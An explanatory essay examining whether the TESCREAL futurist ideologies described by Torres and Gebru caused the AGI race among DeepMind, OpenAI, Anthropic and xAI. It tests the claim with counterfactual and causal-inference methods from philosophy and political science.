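# Would the AGI race exist without techno-utopian ideologies? The claim and how to test it

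## The claim and the companies it is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that could do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. Several well-funded companies say openly that they mean to build one, and each wants to get there before the others. That competition, which took shape from about 2015, is the AGI race. Four companies figure in most accounts of how it began:

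- DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014
- OpenAI, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded in 2015
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021
- xAI, which Musk founded in 2023

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work at Google, think that money, the obvious explanation for the AGI race, explains only part of it. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for a family of seven techno-utopian ideologies which, they argue, drive the race. A more neutral name for them is the futurist ideologies. Torres was a believer for years and worked as a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Gebru first encountered these ideas as an AI researcher and, by her own account, avoided the people who held them for as long as she could.

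In its strongest form, the argument implies that without the futurist ideologies, hardly anyone would be pursuing AGI and there would be no race today. We call this the strong claim. It takes fairly close reading to tell whether Torres or Gebru ever makes it.

People define AGI differently. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online digest of Gebru and Torres's main paper, compares several definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who edited the first book on AGI in 2007, wanted a program that controls itself and has its own thoughts, worries and feelings. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls this an illusion of consensus, in which a shared word hides disagreement about the goal. The choice between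 these two definitions affects how necessary ideology looks. Any profit-seeking company might want a machine that does most paid work, but it is much harder to see why a company would want one with its own worries and feelings unless somebody there already had a larger vision in mind.

### Seven ideologies and an acronym

The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism, roughly in the order in which the movements appeared.

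Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to re-engineer themselves, with much longer lives, stronger minds and perhaps new senses. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and the modern movement dates from the late 1980s. Its first organised form was Extropianism, a libertarian movement devoted to free markets and limitless expansion. Max More and Tom Morrow founded its Extropy Institute in 1988. Singularitarians expect a "Singularity", a moment when self-improving AI surpasses human understanding, and they want to help bring it about. Cosmism, in the modern version set out in Goertzel's 2010 manifesto, adds the ambition to spread through space and rebuild the universe.

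The last three ideologies look tamer. Rationalism here is a community with little connection to Descartes. It grew up around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and its members try to train themselves out of biased thinking. Many of them concluded early on that AI was among the most important problems in the world. Effective Altruism, a movement that began with global poverty, uses evidence and explicit calculation to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. Longtermism grew out of it. Its moderate form holds that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, and its radical form holds that this is the key priority.

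Convenience was a major reason for the acronym. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a live event in July 2023, Torres recalls that their draft became unmanageable when they had to list all the affiliations of one person after another, such as Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the Singularity, works closely with Goertzel, has strong ties to Rationalists and Effective Altruists, and helped to found longtermism.

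But Gebru and Torres also hold that the seven belong together. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), which summarizes their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists four things they say the ideologies share: common roots and overlapping membership, a quasi-religious belief in coming paradise or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence in the technology industry. Gebru and Torres trace the roots to twentieth-century eugenics. That argument is relevant to judging the movement, but it doesn't settle whether the movement caused the race. Torres calls anyone with links to more than one of the seven a "TESCREAList", which is a loose test, and Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative at all.

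Of these beliefs, longtermism has the most explicit argument for wanting to build AGI, and Torres lays it out with numbers. About 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty. Bostrom has estimated that 10<sup>58</sup> people could one day live in the accessible universe, most of them digital minds in computer simulations. That makes nearly 10<sup>49</sup> possible future people for every poor person now alive. Someone who wants to help as many people as possible, and weighs them all equally, will therefore focus on the far future. AGI then seems to determine how that future goes. A superintelligent machine could work out how to stop ageing and settle other galaxies if humans controlled it, but if it escaped their control it could kill everybody, and none of the 10<sup>58</sup> would ever live.

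So the same reasoning gives people grounds both to build AGI and to be terrified of it. This is why the family includes founders of AI companies as well as Yudkowsky, who wants those companies stopped. Torres regards this as a dispute within the family, mostly about timing, since Yudkowsky does want superintelligence once someone knows how to make it safe. That may be a fair reading of Yudkowsky, but his opposition still complicates the causal claim, because without these beliefs the race would lack some of its founders and also some of its most determined opponents.

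### From a mailing list to four companies

The causal story begins with the Extropians, a small group who discussed AI, mind uploading and life in space on a mailing list in the 1990s. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both members. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to work on superintelligent AI, and the investor Peter Thiel gave it more than $1.6 million. People around the institute ran yearly Singularity Summits from 2006. Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel for the 2007 book.

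In 2010, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind with the explicit aim of building AGI. Hassabis asked Thiel for money at Thiel's California mansion after that year's Summit. Thiel invested, as did Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and donor who later co-founded two institutes devoted to the risk of human extinction.

The next step was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which warned that the default outcome of an AGI with the wrong goals was doom and promised something close to paradise if people got it right. Musk took the warning seriously and began telling audiences that AI researchers were "summoning the demon". Google bought DeepMind the same year. As Gebru tells it, Musk and his circle panicked about Google owning the technology and decided they needed their own, "open" DeepMind. The result in 2015 was OpenAI, to which Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion.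 Open Philanthropy, the main Effective Altruist funder, added $30 million in 2017, too late to have helped found the company.

A founder's testimony also supports this step. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. This is stronger evidence than a long list of shared donors and conference guests because it identifies an influence on a particular decision, though Altman made the statement long after that decision.

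The pattern then repeated. Some of OpenAI's staff, many with ties to Effective Altruism, thought the company was taking safety too lightly and left to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had set out to get rich to give the money to Effective Altruist causes. Torres told Religion News Service that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company". In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and then started xAI. Gebru told her audience that he announced xAI the next day, but Globaia, following the later paper, puts the gap at three months.

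xAI's financial link is the weakest in this chain. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI's name, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

A larger difficulty for the claim is that every new company from 2014 on was a response to an older one. Musk did not want Google to have AGI, OpenAI's dissidents did not trust Altman with it, and Musk then found that he had lost control of OpenAI. Gebru herself reads Musk this way. She says he consistently announces an apocalypse and starts his own company whenever he cannot control one that is trying to build AGI. Ideology may well have shaped what he feared. Still, not wanting a rival to own an important technology is a very ordinary business motive, and it could have kept the race going once someone had started it. The case for ideology therefore depends heavily on DeepMind,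 the first company in the sequence, which had no earlier AGI company of comparable standing to react to.

### The researchers from outside

Almost none of these people invented the technology, which is a gap in the story so far. Today's AI systems are built with deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Its leading figures, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had worked on neural networks at universities for decades.

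When someone at the 2023 event asked where Hinton fitted in, Gebru said that DeepMind and OpenAI had brought the "deep learning crew", who did not necessarily belong to the futurist movement, together with people who did belong to it and who had companies and money. Her main example is Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's who co-founded OpenAI and, as she sees it, came to share the ideology. She said that Bengio, whom she knew, had no part in it either until he spoke to Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, after which he too began warning of catastrophe.

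Torres, who was in the movement before the merger, remembers people there asking how they could get researchers like Hinton and Bengio to take superintelligence seriously. For years they had little success. Gebru remembers AI researchers laughing at Musk's talk of demons.

These recollections give the causal claim some support. If the experts thought AGI was a silly topic around 2012, the people who decided to found a company around it probably had some other reason to believe in it. But the merger also limits what ideology can explain. By Gebru's own account, deep learning did not come from the futurist movement. The movement supplied a goal, early money and some institutions, and attached them to a technique that people outside it were already improving. Her account does not address whether those people would have pursued the same goal a few years later, as the technique got better.

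### How much Gebru and Torres claim

Torres's first long public statement of the thesis, in June 2023, is fairly careful. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig, calls the ideologies "a central reason" why companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind are trying to create AGI "in the first place". Torres acknowledges that Microsoft and Google "of course" want to make money and expect AI to raise shareholder value, but calls this "only part of the picture" and the ideologies "no less integral". Torres makes an even more modest claim about the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind, saying the companies were "partly the result of longtermists".

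Gebru and Torres's main paper, *The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence*, followed in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. In the abstract, reproduced in *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they say the framework "motivates much of this goal" of building AGI, which makes the claim one of degree. Elsewhere in the paper, as Jaiswal quotes it, they write that "TESCREAList ideologies drive the AGI race", and add that not everyone who works towards AGI holds these views. That addition is sensible and protects the thesis from an easy objection, since thousands of engineers can work on AGI for the salary while a handful of founders and funders decide what the work is for.

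In their paper, Gebru and Torres ask which ideologies are driving the race. To find out, they read what leading figures in the AGI movement have written, use investigative reporting to follow projects and money between organisations, and draw on existing histories of eugenics and transhumanism. This is a good way to learn who believed what and who paid whom, but a much weaker way to learn what would have happened without those ideologies. By asking which ideologies drive the race, they already assume that some ideology does, and their method finds links to ideology without weighing them against profit, rivalry or scientific curiosity. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, made the related complaint to Religion News Service that their framework ignores many other strands in the history of AI.

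AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the promise of a transformed society as central to how AI companies pitch themselves to investors. If so, even an executive with no utopian beliefs would have good commercial reasons to sound utopian, so utopian speeches are poor evidence of what the speaker believes. Private letters and early choices, made before there was anyone to sell to, should count for more.

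By July 2025 Torres was making a stronger claim. They told the journalist Tom Midlane, in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, that AI companies came into existence "almost entirely because of these utopian ideologies". Two years earlier their wording was "partly". Torres still calls capitalism "a big part of the equation", above all for Mark Zuckerberg and the people who run Google and Amazon, and describes the ideologies as the other half. They also allow that Meta, Zuckerberg's company, may be an exception among the major AI companies. This was a conversation, and people speak more loosely than they write, but it is the plainest version of what can be called the founding claim, that without the futurist ideologies the particular companies that began the race would not exist.

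Another remark in the same interview counts against the claim. Torres says longtermism appeals to billionaires because it gives them a "superficially plausible moral excuse for what they want to do anyway", which is to ignore the poor and pursue pet projects such as settling space and merging brains with AI. If they want to do these things anyway, the ideology is not what makes them do it. The justification hypothesis is that the beliefs mainly provided reasons for what money, rivalry or ambition would have brought about anyway. Torres does not apply it to the founding of the AI companies, and a person can consistently think that Musk uses longtermism to excuse his neglect of the poor while transhumanism inspired DeepMind. But someone who accepts this explanation in the first case needs a reason to reject it in the second.

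Torres made a different kind of claim in November 2025, in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, a ZNetwork interview with Doug Henwood. "You just cannot understand what's going on in Silicon Valley", Torres says, and especially not the race to build AGI, without some grasp of these ideologies. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that the ideologies caused the race. Similarly, a colony may have existed for its sugar even if nobody can understand its governor's speeches without knowing about missionaries and the supposed duty to civilise.

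Torres has also acknowledged how much money now drives the race. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Torres calls for an immediate end to the race but concedes that there is "so much money in the mix" that the end of the world is easier to imagine than an end to the race. The race may have started for quite different reasons from those that keep it going.

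Torres gives the broadest and most recent wording of the claim in *TESCREAL*, an entry for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Society* that was still forthcoming in May 2026. Torres writes of ideologies that have "inspired, launched, sustained, and accelerated this race", and presents the framework as a way to get at the race's "root causes". On this account, the race emerged in order to realise utopia. The entry's summary does not mention profit.

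None of these formulations is the strong claim that the race would not exist without the ideologies, and it would be unfair to attribute that claim to Torres or Gebru, who have not written it. "A central reason" and "almost entirely because" don't describe what would have happened without the ideologies. "Root causes" comes closest, since people usually expect a thing to disappear once its root is gone. The strong claim is still worth testing because readers are likely to infer it from that phrase, and because Torres calls understanding the ideologies crucial for combating the race.

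To get from the founding claim to the strong claim, we also have to assume that nobody else would have started the race. That assumption could be false even if Torres is entirely right about DeepMind and OpenAI. Google had the money and many of the researchers, and it or some other company or government might have begun a similar race five or ten years later for its own reasons. In that case, the ideologies changed when the race began and who took part, which is the weaker timing claim.

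## What exactly is supposed to be removed from history

Nobody can test the claim that the AGI race would never have happened without the futurist ideologies until they know what is supposed to be removed from history. Perhaps Max More never started the Extropy Institute, Peter Thiel donated no money, or nobody ever thought that a machine might become more intelligent than a person. The claim could be true in one of these cases and false in another. Whoever makes it also has to specify what stays the same in the altered history and what exactly fails to happen there.

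### Movement, money or idea

The smallest change removes only the funding. Thiel, Musk and Tallinn are as rich as before but have no interest in superintelligence, so DeepMind's founders have to find other investors in 2010. A larger change removes the organised movement: the Extropian mailing list, the Singularity Institute and its Summits, LessWrong, and the longtermist institutes and donors. Hassabis then can't meet Thiel at a Summit, and *Superintelligence* probably isn't there for Musk to read.

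The largest removal takes away the idea of superhuman machines. This makes the strong claim almost trivially true, since nobody would race to build something that nobody had thought of. It also has little to do with the seven ideologies, because the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, more than twenty years before the Extropians organised.

Torres seems to mean the movement together with its doctrines, but the definition of who belongs to it has changed. In 2023, anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies counted as a TESCREAList. In a later essay, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres requires a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that people ought to create one or more posthuman species, either by transforming themselves or by building machines that replace them. Torres adds that Gebru may see this differently. Under the newer definition,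 an Effective Altruist who buys malaria nets and has no wish for a posthuman future need not be removed from history.

The same essay makes a much broader claim, that "Nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist." If that is right, removing transhumanism means changing the minds of nearly everyone in the industry, and it is hard to predict what they would do instead. One reader guessed that under 20% of technology workers are transhumanists, and Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. None of the three offers a survey. A belief that everybody shared could still be a necessary background condition, as oxygen is for a fire, but it would do little to explain why a few people founded AGI companies while others in the industry sold advertising.

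Torres also suggests that the seven ideologies grew out of what Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron called the "Californian ideology" in 1995, a blend of hippie freedom and free enterprise, and, further back, out of capitalism and Baconianism, the belief that science should give people power over nature. Torres has not published on this and offers it as a good subject for a doctoral thesis. If the suggestion is right, it creates a problem for the counterfactual, because something similar might well develop under another name if we removed the seven ideologies but left capitalism and Baconianism in place.

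### The nearest world

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of statements like this in *Counterfactuals* (1973). For Lewis, a possible world is a complete way things could have gone. Leaving aside impossible suppositions, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. On this account, the strong claim is that there is no AGI race today in the worlds that lack futurist ideologies but are otherwise most like ours. A more remote world that lacks those ideologies and still has an AGI race is not a counterexample.

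The answer then depends on what makes one world closer to ours than another. Kit Fine, another philosopher, pointed out a problem in 1975. It seems true that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses the button and a wire fails is far more like ours than a world in ruins is. Lewis answered in 1979 by ranking the kinds of similarity. Roughly, the closest world matches ours exactly until shortly before the change, departs from it through one small "miracle", and then follows the same laws of nature. Approximate resemblance after the change counts for little or nothing.

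Under Lewis's ranking, we have to make the change, leave everything else as it was at that moment, and work out what the remaining people and companies would have done. We can't conclude that the race would have happened anyway just because a world in which somebody else starts an AGI race in about 2015 resembles ours more than a world with no race does.

Historians follow a similar rule of changing as few established facts as possible. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin call it the minimal-rewrite rule in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). It works well for a single event that could easily have gone differently, such as Hassabis attending Thiel's party, but less well for a worldview that many people held for three decades.

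Extropianism is the best candidate for a small change to history, because Torres's essay places everything else in the bundle "downstream from Extropianism". Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both took part in the Extropian movement. Yudkowsky later founded Rationalism, hired Goertzel at the Singularity Institute, and set up the Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and Thiel. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, had once worked for Goertzel. In the counterfactual, More and Morrow never meet, and nobody starts the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 or the institute that followed it in the early 1990s. If Torres is right about the descent, most of what followed would disappear or look quite different.

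But the same people are still alive in that world. They read the same science fiction, and in the 1990s they all get email. Some would probably have found one another on a different mailing list. A small change to history may therefore not remove the ideologies, and one large enough to be sure of removing them would alter much else. A workable compromise is to remove the organised movement, the beliefs its institutions spread and the money those beliefs attracted, and to keep science fiction, the older speculation about thinking machines, university research on neural networks, fast graphics chips, Google's profits, and the talents and ambitions of the people who became founders.

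### Whether the seven come out together

This compromise treats the movement as one thing. Brennan objects that Torres confuses what people believe with the premises of the arguments they are having. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it have blood on their hands. Brennan grants that both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will get strange quickly, that AI will do much to determine how it goes, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats would also look much alike to a medieval peasant, who would notice that both want elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws. The peasant would be right about that, and would have learned something about liberal democracy, but would be wrong to infer that Republicans and Democrats have the same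 beliefs.

The objection has an awkward consequence, which Brennan doesn't draw, for the counterfactual. If shared premises hold the group together, removing the group means removing those premises. One of them, that human minds aren't special, is close to a working assumption of AI research in general. Without it, the race may well vanish, but so might the rest of the field, so we would learn nothing about Extropians.

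James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, object to the acronym TESCREAL from the left. In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they share some of the criticisms of these philosophies and of the technology elite. But they think the acronym encourages conspiratorial analysis, and that each philosophy has a progressive wing which its critics ignore. They discussed the acronym's faults again on Bungacast's podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). If they are right about the progressive wings, transhumanism alone doesn't determine whether its followers found AI companies or campaign for public healthcare, and some other factor, perhaps venture capital, is needed for the belief to lead to a company.

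Torres calls the charge of conspiracy theory "risible" because the thesis describes which ideas gave rise to a worldview, and complains that Hughes and Sennesh relied on a handful of social media posts from before Torres and Gebru had published anything on the subject. Torres replies to Brennan that nobody claimed all TESCREALists think alike. Torres imagines a map of ideologies six feet wide, on which the seven occupy different places up close but merge into one when seen from across the room. Torres and Gebru's own views are more than five feet away from them on the map. Torres's evidence for grouping the seven is a list of the people, money and institutions they share. For example, Bostrom's institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism had offices in the same building, and Nick Beckstead helped to found longtermism and was active on Rationalist websites. Gebru adds that they all go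 to the same conferences.

This is a good answer if the thing to be removed is a social network. People who share offices, donors and conferences form a network that could have been absent, even if they disagree. That doesn't show that all seven ideologies helped cause the race, and the dates suggest that they did not all do so at the start. Goertzel published the cosmist manifesto in 2010, the year DeepMind began, and Torres dates the rise of longtermism among Effective Altruists to the early 2010s. Bostrom had published the main longtermist calculation in 2003, so the idea was available. Still, the founding of DeepMind depends mostly on transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism, while Effective Altruism and longtermism matter more for OpenAI and Anthropic.

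### What fails to happen

The outcome needs to be defined as carefully as the thing removed. "DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI" is a very specific outcome, and almost any disturbance before 2010 could prevent it. "Several well-funded organisations compete openly to build AGI" is broader and could come about in more ways. "Companies build powerful general-purpose AI" is broader still. The word "openly" matters because, without the futurist ideologies, Google and Microsoft might have sold much the same chatbots as office software, with nobody announcing a race to AGI. The strong claim would then be true, but mostly because the companies used different words for similar work.

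The four versions of the claim differ mainly in the outcome they concern.

| Version | The particular companies without the ideologies | An AGI race today without the ideologies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claim | At most an isolated one exists | No |
| Founding claim | They do not exist | Left open |
| Timing claim | Left open | Depends on the delay; a race comes eventually |
| Justification hypothesis | They or close equivalents exist, with different speeches | Yes |

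The founding and timing claims are compatible. The strong and timing claims can also both be true, because the strong claim is only about today: if the ideologies brought the race forward by forty years, there would be no race now without them. If the delay without them would have been short enough for a race to have started by now, only the timing claim is true. Someone who says "there would be no race" and someone who says "it would only have come later" may therefore disagree only about the length of the delay.

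Torres has also said that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all "emerge directly out of the TESCREAL movement". Because this claim is about particular companies, on its own it supports the middle column of the table but has no bearing on the right-hand one.

### Causes that were needed and causes that came first

A necessary cause is one without which the outcome would not have occurred. OpenAI's existence was a necessary cause of Anthropic's founding, because Anthropic's founders resigned from OpenAI to start it. But an outcome this specific has many necessary causes, including the founders' births. Showing that the ideologies were necessary for a particular company therefore establishes less than it seems to, unless no similar company would have existed without them.

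The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a weaker idea in 1965 that better fits how people ordinarily talk about causes. When investigators say that a short circuit caused a house fire, they mean that it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire. They can say this even if the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler, and even if the house could have burned for another reason. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

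DeepMind's founding fits this pattern. Suppose three things were together sufficient for it: founders who wanted to build AGI, an investor willing to pay for research with no product in sight, and neural networks promising enough to try. The futurist movement supplied the investor and perhaps much of the founders' motivation, so the movement was an INUS condition of DeepMind and it is fair to call it a cause. But an ambitious research chief, Google's advertising income and the same neural networks may have been a second sufficient set. The strong claim requires that every set that could have produced a race by now include the ideologies, whereas phrases such as "a central reason" and "drive the AGI race" require only that one such set included them.

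OpenAI may be a case of overdetermination, in which two causes are both at work and each is enough to produce the outcome. Musk feared an AGI that escaped human control, a fear that Bostrom's book encouraged, and he also did not want Google to own the technology. If either motive alone would have been enough to get the company funded, removing either the ideology or the rivalry changes nothing. A simple "but for" test then gives the absurd result that neither of them caused OpenAI. So even if the ideologies were not necessary, they could still have been a cause.

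Preemption is harder to detect. In the philosophers' stock example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone gets there first. Suzy broke the bottle, though it would have broken without her. In a harder variant, Billy sees Suzy throw and puts his stone down, so there is no second stone to show that he would have broken the bottle. Google may have been in Billy's position. It bought DeepMind in 2014, and a company that has just bought an AGI laboratory has much less reason to start another, so the purchase may have removed the best evidence of what Google would have done otherwise. Anthropic's early funding raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Most of it came from Bankman-Fried's companies, and we can't tell from that whether a less idealistic investor would have stepped in without them.

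Torres now centres the framework on the question of which ideologies one must mention in an exhaustive explanation of how the race began and why it continues. Torres answers that all seven are needed and challenges critics such as Seth Lazar to tell the story without them. Perhaps nobody can, but the strong claim could still be false because of preemption. An exhaustive account of the broken bottle has to mention Suzy even if Billy was standing behind her and would have broken it anyway.

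### The length of the delay

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the strong claim demands. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that in a world without the futurist ideologies, each year from 2010 brings the same probability *h* that someone starts a serious AGI company for other reasons. The chance that nobody does so in a given year is 1 − *h*, and the chance that nobody does so for fifteen years running is (1 − *h*)<sup>15</sup>. The chance of at least one such company within fifteen years is therefore

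1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>15</sup>.

If *h* is 10%, the chance that such a company would have appeared within 15 years is 79%. If *h* is 3%, the chance is 37%, and it takes about 23 years to reach 50%. To be 90% confident that no such company would have appeared, we need (1 − *h*)<sup>15</sup> to be at least 0.9, which puts *h* below about 0.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of one appearing takes roughly a century to reach 50%. The strong claim therefore requires that other people would almost never have started such a company, not just that they were slow or sceptical in 2010.

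A constant *h* is unrealistic because neural networks improved a great deal during those years. Suppose *h* was only 0.5% for the first five years, when most experts found the subject embarrassing, and 10% for the next ten. The chance of a company is then 66%. Early scepticism among researchers therefore does little to support the strong claim if they later changed their minds for technical reasons. Even a single year at 10% is the most that 90% confidence in the claim allows.

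The strong claim is easier to defend than this suggests, because a first company might attract no rivals, and a single company is not a race. If there is only an even chance that a first company sets off a race within the period, the limit on *h* doubles to about 1.5% a year, which is still very low. Uncertainty about *h* weakens the claim. Someone who thinks 10% and 0.5% are equally likely values should put the chance of a company within fifteen years at 43%, which doesn't justify confidence either way.

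We can't determine what *h* was from any of this. Companies that entered later are an imperfect guide, because most had already watched DeepMind and OpenAI, and their interest in AGI may have come partly from that example.

### Reasons and excuses

Under the justification hypothesis, the ideologies made little difference to *h*. Torres's remark about a moral excuse for billionaires fits this well, although it did not concern the founding of AI companies. In the same interview, Torres calls longtermism "just another example on the list of excuses" that white people in rich countries have used for not helping others. This is a case of preemption, because if longtermism had not been available, the next excuse on the list would have served.

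Gebru similarly told Truthdig's audience that the ideology is a secular religion that "aligns very well with large corporations" and with the billionaires who fund it, because they can keep their fortunes instead of giving them up for people alive now, and can believe that their intellect and money are needed to save humanity. Her example is Musk, who she says can treat a racial discrimination case at his factory as a small matter compared with the far future.

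If she is right, rich people took up these ideas at least partly because the ideas served their interests. That weakens the founding claim, though less than it might appear, because an excuse can still be necessary. A billionaire who wants an AGI company for selfish reasons still has to recruit researchers, and some of them might refuse to work for a selfish project but gladly join one that promises to save the world. The pure justification hypothesis holds only if another story would have recruited them just as well. Andreessen's case for AI includes economic growth and curing disease, which people can want without believing in digital minds. It is much less clear whether those aims would have persuaded a talented researcher to pursue AGI in 2010, when ordinary AI already promised some of the same benefits.

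### Engines and brakes

Removing the movement also removes people who want to stop the race. Torres thinks this opposition is shallower than it looks, and compares Yudkowsky with Gil Verdon, a leading advocate of building superintelligence as fast as possible. As Torres describes them, both want superintelligent machines to fill the universe and could accept the end of biological humanity under some conditions. Torres calls the two worldviews "identical twins" apart from Yudkowsky's demand for a halt until someone can give the machines human values.

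That may be enough for comparing utopias, but the remaining difference is what matters for a question about causes, because Verdon wants people to build AGI now and Yudkowsky wants them to stop. Torres also credits longtermists with pioneering AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced systems under control, and traces the 2023 call for a six-month pause to the same movement. Removing the futurist ideologies from history would remove this opposition and safety work along with DeepMind's first investors.

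It is doubtful that the movement's attempts to slow AI development have slowed it much. The leading companies did not pause in 2023. Some of the warnings even sped development up, as Bostrom's did by helping to turn Musk into a founder of OpenAI. People who insist that a technology will be all-powerful are also advertising it, whatever they intend, so we can't work out the movement's net effect by counting its optimists and pessimists.

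The two effects may also have come at different times. The movement's money and enthusiasm mattered most around 2010, when few other people would pay for AGI research. Its opposition to the race became prominent only once the race was well under way. Without the movement, the race might have started later and then moved faster, among companies that had heard far less about the risk of losing control of AI.

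## How to test whether an idea was necessary

Nobody can rerun the years since 1988 without the futurist movement to see whether an AGI race develops. Political scientists face the same problem with wars and revolutions. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that without experiments they have only two ways to test a supposed cause. They can imagine that it was absent and argue about what would have followed, or they can look for real cases that resemble the one they are studying but lack the cause.

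His reason is statistical. The degrees of freedom in a comparison are the number of cases, minus the number of possible explanations, minus one. With one AGI race and one explanation, the result is −1, and adding money and rivalry as explanations lowers it to −3. To say what caused the race, a researcher therefore has to add cases, real or imaginary. Case studies that seem to add none usually rely on an imaginary case implicitly.

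### Imagining the race without the movement

An argument about an imaginary case rests on facts about the period and general principles about how people behave. Fearon's main example is the First World War. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera blamed it partly on a "cult of the offensive", the widespread belief that whoever attacked first would have a great advantage. He assumed that the leaders of 1914 would have acted rationally if they had known how strong defence was, and concluded that the July crisis would probably have stayed a small Balkan affair. Scott Sagan replied that great powers with purely defensive armies couldn't have protected their allies, which might have led to wars of another kind.

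Sagan's objection concerns what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability. A counterfactual argument fails if it holds fixed something that affects the outcome and that the imagined change would also have altered. An argument that removes DeepMind from history but assumes Google would still not have started its own AGI laboratory may make this mistake, because buying DeepMind gave Google a good reason not to start one.

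Fearon expects small causes, such as a single decision, to meet this requirement more easily than large ones, such as nationalism. This makes the founding claim easier to test than the strong claim.

The social theorist Jon Elster worried that some counterfactuals are illegitimate. A theory of technical change good enough to predict when Americans without railways would have invented the petrol engine would probably also imply that they were bound to build railways. Similarly, a theory that could predict when other people would have founded AGI companies might imply that California was bound to produce something like Extropianism. Fearon answers that an inevitable event can still be a cause. We can ask what Extropianism contributed even if it was bound to arise, provided that removing it doesn't also remove other causes.

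Comparing the importance of two causes takes more work. Torres calls capitalism a big part of the equation and the ideologies the other half. To defend that division, we would need to imagine one history with believers but no rich technology companies and another with the companies but no believers, then argue that a race is about equally likely in both.

Tetlock and Belkin's 1996 book lists six criteria for a good counterfactual. The argument should specify exactly what changes and what follows. The principles that connect the two should be consistent with the change and with each other (cotenable). The counterfactual should alter as few well-established historical facts as possible (the minimal-rewrite rule). The connecting principles should also fit well-established theories, fit well-established statistics, and have implications that people can check against other real-world evidence.

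Checking elsewhere is especially useful here because much of the case for the strong claim relies on the principle that no ordinary company pays for years of research with no product in sight. If that is true, we should find few other companies that have funded such research. But the American telephone company AT&T paid for basic physics at Bell Laboratories for decades. The principle is therefore too strong as it stands, though AT&T was a regulated monopoly and could afford to wait for results.

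It also matters who offers the counterfactual. Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers University, notes that political leaders defend their policies by describing the disasters that any other choice would have brought. The head of an AI company has a similar interest in believing that someone less careful would have built AGI anyway.

### Clues within a single case

Process tracing tests rival explanations of a single case. An investigator works out what evidence should appear in letters, accounts and dates if each explanation is right, then looks for it. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, grades these predictions by certainty and uniqueness. A prediction is certain if it must come true when the explanation is right, and unique if no rival explanation makes it. He names four kinds of test, based on whether the prediction is certain, unique, both or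 neither.

A founder's attendance at a Singularity Summit is a *straw in the wind*, weak evidence of whether the founder hopes to build utopia, because many believers never attend such events and some people go only to find investors.

A *hoop test* has high certainty and low uniqueness. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. For an AI laboratory, the test is whether futurist ideas or money reached the founders before they founded it. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI fails this test as a cause of the founding because it came more than a year later. Passing proves little, since many people in Silicon Valley encountered these ideas but never started an AGI company.

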